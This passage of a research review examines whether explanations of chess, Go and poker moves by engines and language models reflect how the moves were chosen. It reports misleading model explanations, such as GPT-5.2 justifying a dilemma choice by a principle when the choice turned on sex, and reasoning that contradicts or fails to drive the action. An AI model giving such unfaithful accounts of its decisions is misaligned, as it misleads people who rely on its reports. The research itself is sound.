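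Cui and colleagues tried the descriptions on o3 and on gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model that plays much worse. They report uncertainties of about 0.01 to 0.06 for the averages below.

| What the player received | o3 as player | gpt-oss-120b as player |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Concept words | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| o3's description based on concept words | 0.648 | 0.475 |
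| o3's description of the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same, revised after feedback | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish's own moves, for comparison | 0.877 | 0.877 |

For o3, a description of the tree closed three quarters of the gap between unaided and optimal play. Concept words alone lowered its score by 0.011, and a description based on them raised it by 0.026, but both changes were within the uncertainty. In a puzzle where Black's only legal capture was with the king on d6, both language models used the concept words to write descriptions that recommended captures with the queen.

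The weaker player gained much more from o3's concept-based descriptions, rising from 0.195 to 0.475. Cui and colleagues partly attribute this to o3 adding concrete move suggestions from its own knowledge of chess. A description can therefore help a player because of its writer's chess knowledge, even if it conveys nothing more about the engine's strategy.

One row of the table gives results for the tree itself, which contains moves but no reasons. The tree helped o3 at least as much as any description did. The revised description helped gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the tree did, but the difference was within the uncertainties. The descriptions evidently preserve most of the moves. It is much less clear whether the reasons in them help, since a bare list of moves would do well on this test.

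In o3's first description of the same puzzle, the king "calmly captures the d6-knight". The white piece on d6 is a rook, but a player who follows the description still makes the correct move. The description is faithful in Cui and colleagues' sense because a player can recover the strategy from it, even though it names the wrong piece and doesn't explain how Stockfish came to prefer the capture.

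Feedback from a language model did not reliably remove such errors. It brought o3's descriptions up to the level of the raw tree but made gpt-oss-120b's descriptions worse, and o3's score when using the latter fell from 0.795 to 0.678. In the same puzzle, gpt-oss-120b's revised text still recommended capturing on d6, replaced the engine's continuation with an invented one, and described the game as essentially lost for Black.

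### Thirty human players

Cui and colleagues also recruited 30 university students, 25 of whom reported a Chess.com rating. The puzzles came from Murray Chandler's book *Chess Tactics for Kids*, whose printed solutions served as the human descriptions. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's descriptions and ten with o3's. The researchers rotated the puzzles between the three conditions so that none had easier puzzles than the others.

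The students entered a move for every position in a prepared tree. If a student entered a wrong move on the branch the test would have continued, scoring stopped there, because nobody could ask them for further moves afterwards. The scores are therefore upper bounds on what the full procedure would have given. Cui and colleagues tested o3 under the same rule.

| Description | People, three replies | o3, three replies | People, main line only | o3, main line only |
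|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.387 | 0.452 | 0.480 |
| From the book | 0.531 | 0.588 | 0.573 | 0.646 |
| Written by o3 | 0.513 | 0.619 | 0.604 | 0.722 |

With its own text, o3 reached the best possible score, 0.722, on the main line. Both kinds of description helped people in all three rating groups. People did better with o3's text on the main line, but slightly better with the book's when they had to deal with three replies. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3's text conveys the main line well but the variations less well.

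One pair of texts makes it plausible that naming an idea helps a player beyond the moves listed. White's queen captures on d5, Black's queen recaptures, and a knight check on c7 forks king and queen. The book explains that the queen sacrifice is temporary because the fork wins the queen back. The text by o3 gives an answer to each of three replies, and mistakes the black knight on d5 for a pawn. A player who understands the fork can look for it after a reply that isn't listed.

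The differences are too small to be conclusive, though. With three replies, the book leads by 0.018 among people, while the reported spread around each average is about 0.12. The book still leads in the strongest group, rated above 1300, whose main-line scores were 0.663 with the book and 0.657 with o3's text.

### The player as part of the measurement

Any score in this design depends on the player as well as the description, which Cui and colleagues list as a limitation. The player's effect can be large. In their experiment with xiangqi, or Chinese chess, o3 scored 0.083 unaided and 0.453 when given the engine's tree, while the optimal score was 0.651. A player that followed the tree's instructions would have come close to the optimum. Cui and colleagues infer that o3 may use the tree as a hint and rely on its own ability to play, which is weaker in xiangqi.

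The same text can help one player and harm another. Concept-based descriptions by gpt-oss-120b raised that model's own average slightly, from 0.195 to 0.253, but lowered o3's from 0.622 to 0.519. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar split outside games. Language models had to predict how another model would answer altered questions. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, which does more harm to a predictor that would otherwise have guessed correctly.

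### Ideas tested on unseen boards

Press and Golubev test explanations without involving a player. They want an explanation to name something that becomes true after the engine's move but not after a weaker one, such as a passed pawn or a restricted enemy piece. To check this, they have a language model write each idea as a short Python function that takes a board and returns true or false. They call each function a motif, using the word much more broadly than for the patterns players have names for, such as forks and pins.

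Press and Golubev start from 100 positions in master games. In each, the best move keeps an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns, while every other move that Stockfish considered gives at least part of it away. Since the point of a move may appear only later, they judge motifs on boards from further along in the game. Stockfish 18 plays on from both moves and branches into several plausible continuations. The test uses only quiet boards, with neither king in check and no obvious capture available. They come in three kinds:

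- Positives follow the best move and preserve the advantage.
- Negatives follow the weaker move and lack the advantage.
- Nearby negatives follow the best move and share the path of a positive until the player's last turn, when a weaker move throws the advantage away.

Press and Golubev give a language model four positives and four negatives, but no nearby negatives, and ask it to propose motifs that are true of the positives and false of the negatives. They then test each motif on eight unseen positives, eight unseen negatives and eight unseen nearby negatives, and compute the share of correct answers in each group. A motif's generalisation score is the lowest of the three shares.

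Their example is a position in which Black's best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the second-best is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true of the positives and false of the negatives. But on a nearby negative, the pawn is still on d6 and Black's advantage has gone. The pawn's position therefore shows which move Black chose at the start but does little to explain why Black stands better. If the motif were right about all eight positives and all eight negatives but wrong about all eight nearby negatives, its average accuracy across the three groups would be 67%, while its lowest would be zero.

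Language models asked directly for motifs produced many of this kind. For one position, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 proposed a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5. A motif from Claude Opus 5, also by Anthropic, required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. Both motifs fitted the boards shown but scored zero. The models occasionally produced better motifs, such as one from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an advanced white bishop attacking a square next to Black's king, which scored 87.5%.

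### How BinProp finds its motifs

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, builds a set of general motifs before it explains any particular move. It uses 200,000 positions from strong players' games on Lichess. In half of them the side to move is winning, meaning that Stockfish gives it an advantage of 125 to 250 centipawns, and in the other half it is losing by the same margin.

The method then runs a loop of 100 steps. At each step a language model proposes a motif f, and a program measures how much more often it is true of winning positions:

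Δ(f) = share of winning positions where f is true − share of losing positions where f is true

The motif "the player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so Δ is 56 percentage points. The program keeps a motif only if Δ exceeds one point. This threshold is low, so many weak signals pass it.

The program also rejects a new motif if more than 70% of its winning positions fall under an existing motif, unless the new one has the higher Δ and can replace the old. For example, one proposed motif detected particular kinds of extra material and was true of 10,870 winning positions. The player was ahead in material in all of them, so the proposal added nothing to the existing motif for being ahead in material. After a rejection, the language model receives the reason and some boards on which its proposal failed.

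To explain a move, BinProp generates positives and negatives for it and checks how well each stored motif separates them. A motif's fit is the lower of the share of positives where it is true and the share of negatives where it is false. BinProp ranks motifs by fit times Δ, and the evaluation takes up to three from this ranking. This favours broad ideas. Material advantage has a Δ of 0.56, so even with a fit of only 50% it scores 0.28, well above the 0.10 scored by a motif with a perfect fit and a Δ of 0.10.

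The multiplication may not matter much. In a test on the stocks of four models, choosing at random among motifs with an adequate fit worked about as well. Leaving out the check on fit was much worse, cutting Qwen3.5's score from 17.8% to 1.6%.

In the last step, a script records which part of the motif's code returned true and which pieces and squares it used, and fills them into sentence patterns. A language model then makes the result more readable. The text explains why the motif was true of the board, but BinProp's code, unlike the terms in QBKG's remarks, played no part in choosing the move.

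### Scores in four games

BinProp improved the average chess score of all eight language models that Press and Golubev tested, although for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the interval for the gain includes zero. They repeated the experiment for Go, draughts and shogi (Japanese chess), using a strong engine for each game. In the table, each arrow points from the score with direct prompting to the score with BinProp.

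| Language model | Chess | Go | Draughts | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.031 → 0.296 | 0.159 → 0.314 | 0.355 → 0.241 | 0.269 → 0.327 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 → 0.291 | 0.190 → 0.301 | 0.425 → 0.483 | 0.300 → 0.327 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 → 0.254 | 0.181 → 0.303 | 0.371 → 0.497 | 0.297 → 0.313 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 → 0.233 | 0.141 → 0.299 | 0.359 → 0.506 | 0.231 → 0.336 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 → 0.216 | 0.141 → 0.274 | 0.415 → 0.528 | 0.253 → 0.326 |
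| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 → 0.214 | 0.051 → 0.149 | 0.130 → 0.352 | 0.086 → 0.293 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 → 0.205 | 0.245 → 0.300 | 0.393 → 0.502 | 0.275 → 0.329 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 → 0.174 | 0.109 → 0.264 | 0.378 → 0.401 | 0.204 → 0.233 |

Fable 5 gained the most in chess and got worse in draughts, the only decline in the table. The draughts stock came from 16,000 positions instead of 200,000, and direct prompting already worked fairly well there.

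The scores are low in absolute terms. A function that answered at random would be right about half the time in each group, and its lowest score across three groups of eight boards would average about 0.35, which is higher than any model scored with BinProp in chess, Go or shogi. The comparison is a little unfair, because a real motif tends to give the same answer on similar boards and so gets whole groups right or wrong, while random errors spread evenly. Still, a score of 0.296 means that the motifs selected for Fable 5 misjudged, on average, about 70% of the boards in their worst group. Some individual motifs scored 87.5%, however, which random answers would almost never reach.

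BinProp also had more help than direct prompting. With direct prompting, the model saw eight boards, while BinProp had 100 attempts and a check against 200,000 positions scored by Stockfish, so some of the gain must come from selecting from many attempts. In shorter trial runs, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 scored higher when they proposed motifs without getting feedback or seeing earlier proposals. This is weak evidence because each setting was run only once, but it gives no reason to credit the feedback for the gain.

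Many of the stored motifs would also make awkward explanations. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several ideas. One of these holds if the player has a profitable capture, a weak enemy pawn under siege, a safe advanced passed pawn or any of several other assets, so it can be true of two boards for different reasons. This breadth helps a motif cover unseen positions, but a student would learn little from being told that it applies. BinProp's final text avoids this problem by reporting the part that was true on the board in question.

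Press and Golubev asked 15 titled players whether BinProp's explanation or the directly prompted one better explained why one position was better for White or Black. The players preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so an even split remains possible. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. On questions where everyone agreed, the preference for BinProp rose to 74.6%, but the interval widened to between 48.4% and 94.7%. The explanation with the higher generalisation score won 60.8% of all choices, which suggests a link between score and opinion but does not establish a strong one. Because the players judged how well the texts explained the chess, their answers do not show whether either text reflects Stockfish's process.

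### Two tests that disagree

Press and Golubev also ran the method of Cui and colleagues on their own 100 positions, using Fable 5 to write the descriptions and converting the claims into motifs. The method scored 0.024, or 0.028 with the example boards and help repairing faulty code. Direct prompting scored 0.031, and the concept-guided commentary of Kim and colleagues scored 0.051.

So a method that brought o3 close to optimal play in puzzles came last in a test of transferable ideas. Cui and colleagues' descriptions guide a player through the next few moves and were never meant to characterise boards a dozen plies later, so the result does not refute their work. The conversion to code may also have lost something. But a description can evidently help a player choose moves without containing an idea that applies elsewhere.

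Conversely, a motif may generalise without helping a player choose a move. "The enemy king is exposed and yours is safe", for example, may be true throughout a set of winning boards without suggesting what to play. Nobody has tested BinProp's explanations with Tree-Expanded Puzzle Playing, so we don't know whether they help a player. Press and Golubev did check whether their motifs help to choose between continuations. They fitted simple evaluators to sets of ten motifs, with one weight for each motif. Evaluators fitted to sets with higher generalisation scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better, with a correlation of 0.66.

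### What predicting an engine explains

Both designs compare a description with what Stockfish prefers. Cui and colleagues treat the engine as a stand-in for the best strategy. Press and Golubev say their score measures how well ideas distinguish good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning".

There is a respectable case that prediction is evidence of faithfulness all the same. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do with related inputs. If a doctor's assistant program explains a diagnosis by the patient's age, a reader should be able to foresee that a younger patient would get a different answer. Their measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

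gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An observer who goes from 70% to 79% has a gain of 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Language models' explanations of their own answers produced gains of 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues also tried explanations by other models that had given the same answer, and these helped less, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations of its own answers carried information about that model and not just about the question.

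Neither chess study has such a control. It would require two engines that choose the same move in one position but different moves in related positions, with an explanation derived from each. If the explanation from Leela predicted Leela's later choices better than an equally good one derived from Stockfish, it would contain something specific to Leela. With only one engine, a description can succeed because it is true of chess in general. For example, a passed pawn is usually an asset, and any strong engine will tend to rate positions that have one higher.

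Even a description specific to one engine could be wrong about how it works. The philosopher Carl Craver, quoted in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), gives the example of two sticks with logarithmic scales, which reproduce the results of human multiplication even though most people do not multiply that way. Similarly, if the ten-motif evaluators often agreed with Stockfish, this would show that ten yes-or-no features can approximate its judgement on those boards, although Stockfish reaches that judgement by other means.

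Researchers in explainable AI call such a stand-in a surrogate. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, uses "output faithfulness" for the comparison of a surrogate's outputs with the original's, which is another sense of the word. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports, for language models, that two systems can agree in their predictions but differ in which parts of the input matter. This could also happen in chess, because the side with more material often has more active pieces and a safer king. A motif that counts material will match the engine's preferences on most boards, whichever of the three the engine's score depends on.

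Changing the board can narrow this down. If removing a pawn turns a winning evaluation into an equal one, the pawn affected the score, and a commentator who cites it has named a cause in one sense. Nearby negatives partly do this, since they keep most of the game and change its last two plies. But two plies can alter several features at once, and Press and Golubev use nearby negatives to reject poor motifs, not to isolate one feature. Even an experiment that isolated the pawn's effect would not show how the search and the network produced the change in score.

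An explanation can also help a reader predict well while leaving something out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this point about language models, whose written reasoning may let a reader reproduce the answer without mentioning a hint in the prompt that influenced it. The paper argues that such an account can be incomplete without being false, because no short text can list every influence. A chess comment that mentions the passed pawn but omits the pruned alternatives should likewise be judged incomplete rather than false, provided that the passed pawn did matter to the engine.

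A player can learn from a regularity in a strong engine's preferences why one move is better than another, but not whether the engine used that difference. For example, Press and Golubev tried to explain AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. They had another program, KataGo, play on after the move and after three alternatives, and found three stored motifs that were true only after AlphaGo's move. The procedure used only the move itself from AlphaGo, so the explanation would be the same if AlphaGo had picked the move at random.

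## Tests of whether a model's explanation matches its own move

The explanation of AlphaGo's move 37 came from other systems. In self-explanation, the model that chose the move also writes the explanation, so it could draw on whatever led to the choice. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tested whether such explanations are specific enough for a reader to tell which move the model chose. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasoning that models write before they move and measured which parts affect the move.

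### Guessing the move from the explanation

Parfenova gave language models 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess, with difficulty ratings from 500 to 2000. The models had to choose a move and explain it in one of three styles: briefly, as a calculation, or as a lesson. The main results concern GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. A program masked explicit mentions of moves in its explanations. A language model acting as decoder then received the position and the masked text, and guessed the intended move. Recoverability is the share of correct guesses:

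recoverability = moves guessed correctly / number of explanations

Without masking, a phrase such as "the king goes to e6" would make the test trivial because it names the move. The same problem occurs outside games. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that human-written explanations give away the answer about 85% of the time in one collection of questions and 97% in another. It measures the benefit of explanations separately for those that give away the answer and those that do not, then averages the two results, without counting the giveaway as a fault. Parfenova instead deletes the words that give away the answer.

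Parfenova compared each of the decoder's guesses with the move GPT-4.1-mini had chosen and with the puzzle's solution. In one puzzle, GPT-4.1-mini moved a piece from e5 to e6, while the solution was a move from d5 to e4. The decoder guessed e5 to e6, so the explanation identified the chosen move even though it was wrong.

When GPT-4.1-mini decoded its own explanations, recoverability was 0.38 to 0.40 for the chosen move, depending on the style, and 0.06 to 0.09 for the correct move. The brief explanations had slightly higher recoverability than the calculations, although they averaged 44 words and the calculations averaged 146.

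Much of the gap between the two scores is due to weak play. GPT-4.1-mini gave a legal move in about half of its attempts and the correct move in 8%. A clear explanation of a wrong move should lead the reader to that move, so the low score for correct moves is not evidence against the explanations.

The score of about 0.4 is also hard to interpret because the decoder, GPT-4.1-mini, was the same model that had chosen the move. It might often pick the same move again from the position alone, which Parfenova did not test. The score for recovering the chosen move fell below 0.10 with two other decoders, Llama-3.3-70B from Meta and Qwen3-32B from Alibaba. Both still guessed the chosen move more often than the correct one, which they found from at most 2.5% of explanations.

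### What the masked text adds to the board

For 50 of the puzzles, Parfenova varied the input to Llama and Qwen. The strict mask removes move notation, and the maximal mask also removes square names, words about promotion and phrases that describe a move. The random explanations came from other puzzles. The table pools the three styles and counts a missing answer as a wrong guess.

| What the decoder received | Llama: gave any move | Llama: chosen move | Llama: correct move | Qwen: gave any move | Qwen: chosen move | Qwen: correct move |
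|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board only | 0.510 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Explanation only | 0.201 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.121 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Board and strictly masked text | 0.436 | 0.073 | 0.053 | 0.369 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Board and maximally masked text | 0.423 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.450 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Board and random explanation | 0.376 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.389 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
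| Board and unmasked text | 0.879 | 0.680 | 0.113 | 0.826 | 0.737 | 0.113 |

Both decoders found the chosen move most of the time when the text named it, so they could do the task. Llama guessed the chosen move correctly seven times out of about 150 with the board alone and eleven times with strictly masked text. Qwen's correct guesses rose from one to three. The uncertainty intervals for these gains include zero. Llama also found the puzzle's solution eight times with the masked text and never with the board alone. The text may have contained some useful chess information, but eight successes are too few to support a firm conclusion.

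The decoders were also very weak at chess. When Parfenova asked them to solve the 200 puzzles themselves, Llama gave a legal move in 7% of attempts and Qwen in 5%. In many of the other attempts, they gave no usable move. In the controls, they returned a move for fewer than half of the masked explanations, whereas Llama had almost always returned one in the run on all 200 puzzles. A strong player who reads that the king "takes the opposition", meaning it faces the other king with one square between them, can often name the exact move. These decoders probably could not, so their low scores do not show that the explanations lacked the information.

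Masking can remove too little or too much. In a sample of 60 explanations, an automatic check found leftover clues in 57% after strict masking, mainly words about promotion. It found none after maximal masking. But in an endgame, promoting a pawn may be the real reason for a move, so deleting words about promotion may also delete the explanation.

### Irrelevant text and familiar words

An explanation can make the right move more likely without making it the most likely move, and a single guess can't be used to detect this. To measure it, Parfenova had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, score every legal move in the 50 puzzles. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each token given the text before it. A move's score is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. If a move consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5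 and 0.2, its probability is 0.1 and its score is ln 0.1, or about −2.3.

Given only the board, Qwen2.5 ranked the correct move among its top three in 36% to 42% of puzzles. Adding GPT-4.1-mini's explanation with maximal masking changed this rate by −6, +2 and 0 percentage points for the three styles, and none of these changes was distinguishable from no effect. With the same explanations, Qwen2.5 ranked GPT-4.1-mini's chosen move among its top three more often, by 8, 4 and 12 points.

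An explanation of a different puzzle had a larger effect on Qwen2.5 than an explanation of the right one. It lowered the correct move's top-three rate by 16 points when the explanation was brief and by 18 when it was a calculation, and neither 95% interval includes zero. When the explanation was a lesson, the rate fell by only 6 points. Text unrelated to the position evidently influenced Qwen2.5. This matters to anyone who feeds commentary to a language model, but it concerns how Qwen2.5 responded to the text and doesn't show why GPT-4.1-mini chose its moves.

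Parfenova also checked whether explanations used vocabulary expected for the type of endgame, such as promotion and opposition in pawn endings or rook activity and checks in rook endings. A "motif" here is any match with a word list, whether or not the idea was on the board. The recoverability scores in this table come from GPT-4.1-mini as the decoder, with strict masking.

| Endgame | Expected motif named | Explanations | Recoverability of chosen move | Share of chosen moves that were correct |
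|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | No | 27 | 0.259 | 0.111 |
| Pawn | Yes | 93 | 0.548 | 0.140 |
| Rook | No | 35 | 0.400 | 0.143 |
| Rook | Yes | 130 | 0.520 | 0.092 |

Moves were easier to guess from explanations that named a motif, but those moves were hardly more often correct in pawn endings and somewhat less often correct in rook endings. In pawn endings, the moves may have been easier to guess partly because strict masking leaves in the word "promotion", which practically gives the move away when a side has only one advanced pawn. When Parfenova fitted a statistical model that accounted for factors such as the move's legality and the text's length, the link between naming a motif and how easily the move could be guessed was no longer clear.

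A correct move can also come with a false reason. In a smaller trial with positions from a book of endgame studies, a model correctly advanced a pawn to h4 but explained the move as the start of a winning plan. The position was a draw, and the pawn move was the way to hold the draw.

### Why a recognisable move is not a known cause

Parfenova describes recoverability as a behavioural proxy for faithfulness, not as direct evidence of what caused the model's choice. A post-hoc rationalisation can pass the test. A true explanation can also fail if it fits too many moves to identify the one chosen. For example, a model might really choose a move because it leaves the rook in place, but that reason fits every move by another piece.

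Checking an explanation against a different decision is a more demanding test. Mayne and colleagues did this outside games. In one of their cases, a moral dilemma about a vehicle, GPT-5.2 let the vehicle continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It justified this by a principle of not taking active measures. After the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The explanation fitted the first decision and would have passed a recoverability test, but it was misleading about what the decision depended on. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations in the study misled all five models that tried to predict the next answer.

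The corresponding test in chess is to alter the feature that an explanation cites and see whether the player's move changes. This would show little with weak players. Parfenova shifted a king or a pawn in 25 puzzles, and the small model Mistral-7B changed its move in 96% of the altered positions. If a player changes its move after nearly any change to the board, a new move after the cited feature is removed doesn't show that the feature mattered.

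Language models stronger at chess than GPT-4.1-mini were available by the time Parfenova's study appeared in September 2026. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimate ratings of 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Lichess scale. Both avoided a serious mistake on the first move in about 82% of 1,000 tactical puzzles. The results for GPT-4.1-mini don't show whether explanations by these stronger models are more closely tied to how they choose moves or are simply better rationalisations.

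### Reasoning written before the move

When a model reasons first and moves afterwards, researchers can ask it to state its decision and compare the statement with the move, without a decoder. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) applied this test to language models playing Texas Hold'em poker. A program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" found a contradiction between text and action in 26% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the models had to put their decision on a labelled line, the figures were 0.7% and 1.8%. The program had often picked up an action the model mentioned only in passing.

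The reasons themselves supported the decisions less reliably. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42%, when 16.7% was enough to justify staying in. It restated the rule that it should raise if the margin exceeded five points, then called. Wang counted 218 such departures from a rule Haiku had just written down, and all but one were more cautious than the rule. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut these departures from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. An example in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can also produce chess reasoning that does not support the move.

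Chen and colleagues examined longer reasoning, in which models consider moves and replies. The models played four-in-a-row, taking turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns until one lined up four pieces and won. The game is probably rarer than chess in training data, so models have less to remember. There were 27 language models, counting different reasoning settings separately, and each pair played four games. GPT-5 and other proprietary models provide only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models whose full reasoning is available, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at two levels of effort. This left 9,696 pieces of reasoning, one for each turn.

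GPT-5 converted each text into a search tree of the moves the model had explicitly considered. Suppose a model writes that it could play A, to which the opponent might reply B or C, or that it could play D. The tree has two branches, A with two replies and D with none. A simple program could not do this, because models also mention squares when they describe the board. A program that collected every square found 18.1 per text, while a human reader marked only 6.3 as moves under consideration.

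To check GPT-5's work, a person transcribed 140 texts by hand. The two trees were identical in 75% of cases and had the same maximum depth in 98.6%. Their average similarity was 0.956, calculated as follows:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other / size of the larger tree)

GPT-5 found 97% of the moves at the first ply and 84% at the fourth. But it recorded 158 positions three or more plies deep and the person recorded 164, so it did not systematically leave out deep analysis.

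The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.00 to 3.48 plies, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues give four to six plies for people playing the same game, based on *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). The comparison is rough because that study had to infer human search from the moves. Models that considered more first moves won more games, but depth made no measurable difference once breadth was taken into account.

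### Predicting the move from the tree

A tree shows what a model wrote about, but the model may not have used all of it. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted simple formulas that predict the move. All of them give a position a value h by counting patterns, such as two or three pieces in a line that could still become four, and by rewarding pieces near the centre. The weights come from fitting the formula to each language model's own choices. Four versions differ in how they use the tree:

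- The no-tree version ignores the reasoning and values the position immediately after every legal move.
- The myopic version values the position immediately after each first move in the tree and ignores everything deeper.
- The full-tree version values the positions at the ends of the written lines and works backwards by minimax.
- The discount version mixes the value of a position with the value of what follows it.

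The discount formula is

V = (1 − γ) · h + γ · (value of the best next position for the player to move)

where γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the formula is myopic, and at 1 it uses the full tree. The probability of a move is then proportional to e raised to the power V.

Suppose a model considers two moves, X and Y. The position after X has a value of 3 and the position after Y a value of 2, but the model also writes down a strong reply to X that leads to a value of −4, and a reply to Y that leads to a value of 1. The myopic version predicts X with a probability of 73%. The full-tree version gives X less than 1% because it includes the strong reply. With γ = 0.1, the values are 2.3 for X and 1.9 for Y, so X is still more likely. With γ = 0.5, they are −0.5 and 1.5, so Y is more likely.

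The myopic version predicted moves better than the full-tree version for all 13 models with enough data. When the two versions disagreed, the myopic one alone was right 1,236 times and the full-tree one alone was right 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. Both tree-based versions also beat the no-tree version, so the candidate moves listed in the text help to predict the choice, but the deeper lines do not.

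Even the myopic version takes some account of what comes next, because the formula gives a separate weight to positions in which the opponent has three in a line and is one move from winning. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general set of patterns. The myopic version still predicted best, but γ rose to 0.44 for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, 0.21 at high effort and 0.23 for one version of DeepSeek. Deep analysis may therefore have had some weight for these models.

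The extraction also records the moves without the model's judgements of them. If a model wrote that a line four plies deep was winning, the full-tree version replaced that judgement with its own count of patterns, and it could fail because the count was poor. The analysis also leaves out turns on which the chosen move did not appear in the tree, and these are the turns on which the written reasoning is most obviously not the whole cause of the move.

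### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A good prediction still doesn't establish that the text influenced the move. To test whether it did, Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again from what remained. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by the move it discussed and how far ahead the analysis went. The researchers always deleted the paragraphs announcing the final decision so that the model could not copy it.

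| Text deleted in addition to the final decision | Share of turns on which the move changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Everything about the most discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Everything about the chosen move except first-ply paragraphs | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but with paragraphs on the opponent's replies also restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

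Deleting a model's discussion of its chosen move often changed the choice, whereas deleting a similar discussion of a rejected move almost never did. This is the most direct evidence so far that the reasoning a model writes can affect its move. Even so, two of the three models kept their original move on more than 60% of turns when all the text about it was deleted. They may have found the move again from the board or from the description of threats at the start of the reasoning.

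The claim that deep analysis hardly matters is less secure. The researchers count a paragraph as first-ply if it mentions only the candidate move, even if it is a verdict such as "this move looks strong" written after several plies of analysis. Once they restore that verdict, the model can make its final choice without the deeper analysis, but that analysis may still have shaped the verdict.

Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep lines may be sensible, since a language model tracks the board less reliably the further ahead it looks. But a long line followed by a move misleads readers, who will naturally take the end of the line as the reason for the move when the immediate threat may have been enough.

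### Why the results do not carry over to Stockfish

Stockfish does not write any reasoning. A decoder can test whether a second system's comment identifies Stockfish's move, but a high score would only show that the comment is specific. Deleting paragraphs from the comment cannot change Stockfish's choice, so Chen and colleagues' experiment on the text has no equivalent here. Researchers would have to change Stockfish's search or evaluation instead. In the work of Mayne and colleagues, self-explanations had an advantage that may have come from a model's access to its own decisions, and a second system has no such access to Stockfish's decisions.

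A position many plies away can decide which move Stockfish's search selects, so the finding about depth does not apply to Stockfish either. A comment that justifies a move by the final position of the principal variation may be right about Stockfish, but it would probably be wrong about a language model that had written out the same line before moving.

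## How training changes the link between stated reasoning and the move

These tests examined models only after training, so the results do not show how a gap between reasoning and move arises. Three studies from 2026 trained chess-playing language models and tracked how their stated reasoning changed. In the two larger studies, rewarding only the final answer made the moves much better but often made the reasoning a worse guide to them.

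### Single moves and whole lines

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters that gave a legal move in only 8% of test positions before fine-tuning. They trained one copy mainly on single best moves. Given a position, it had to answer without any reasoning, with a move such as f4g2 (the piece on f4 goes to g2). They trained another mainly on best lines, where the answer was four to six plies of an engine's best play followed by the expected change in centipawns. Both copies also received smaller amounts of other material, including reasoning by a larger language model, which taught them to reason before answering.

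The next stage was reinforcement learning on four tasks: playing the best move, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing a piece's legal moves. The reward depended on the answer and not on the quality of the reasoning. In the table, each arrow points from the score before reinforcement learning to the score after it.

| Measure | Trained mainly on single moves | Trained mainly on lines |
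|---|---|---|
| Legal moves played | 55% → 98% | 52% → 93% |
| Average rank of legal moves played (0 = worst, 1 = best) | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.75 |
| Best of five moves found | 29% → 60% | 28% → 57% |
| Worst of five moves found | 33% → 58% | 33% → 62% |
| Moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal | 48% → 83% | 48% → 88% |
| Judged quality of the reasoning (1 to 10) | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 |

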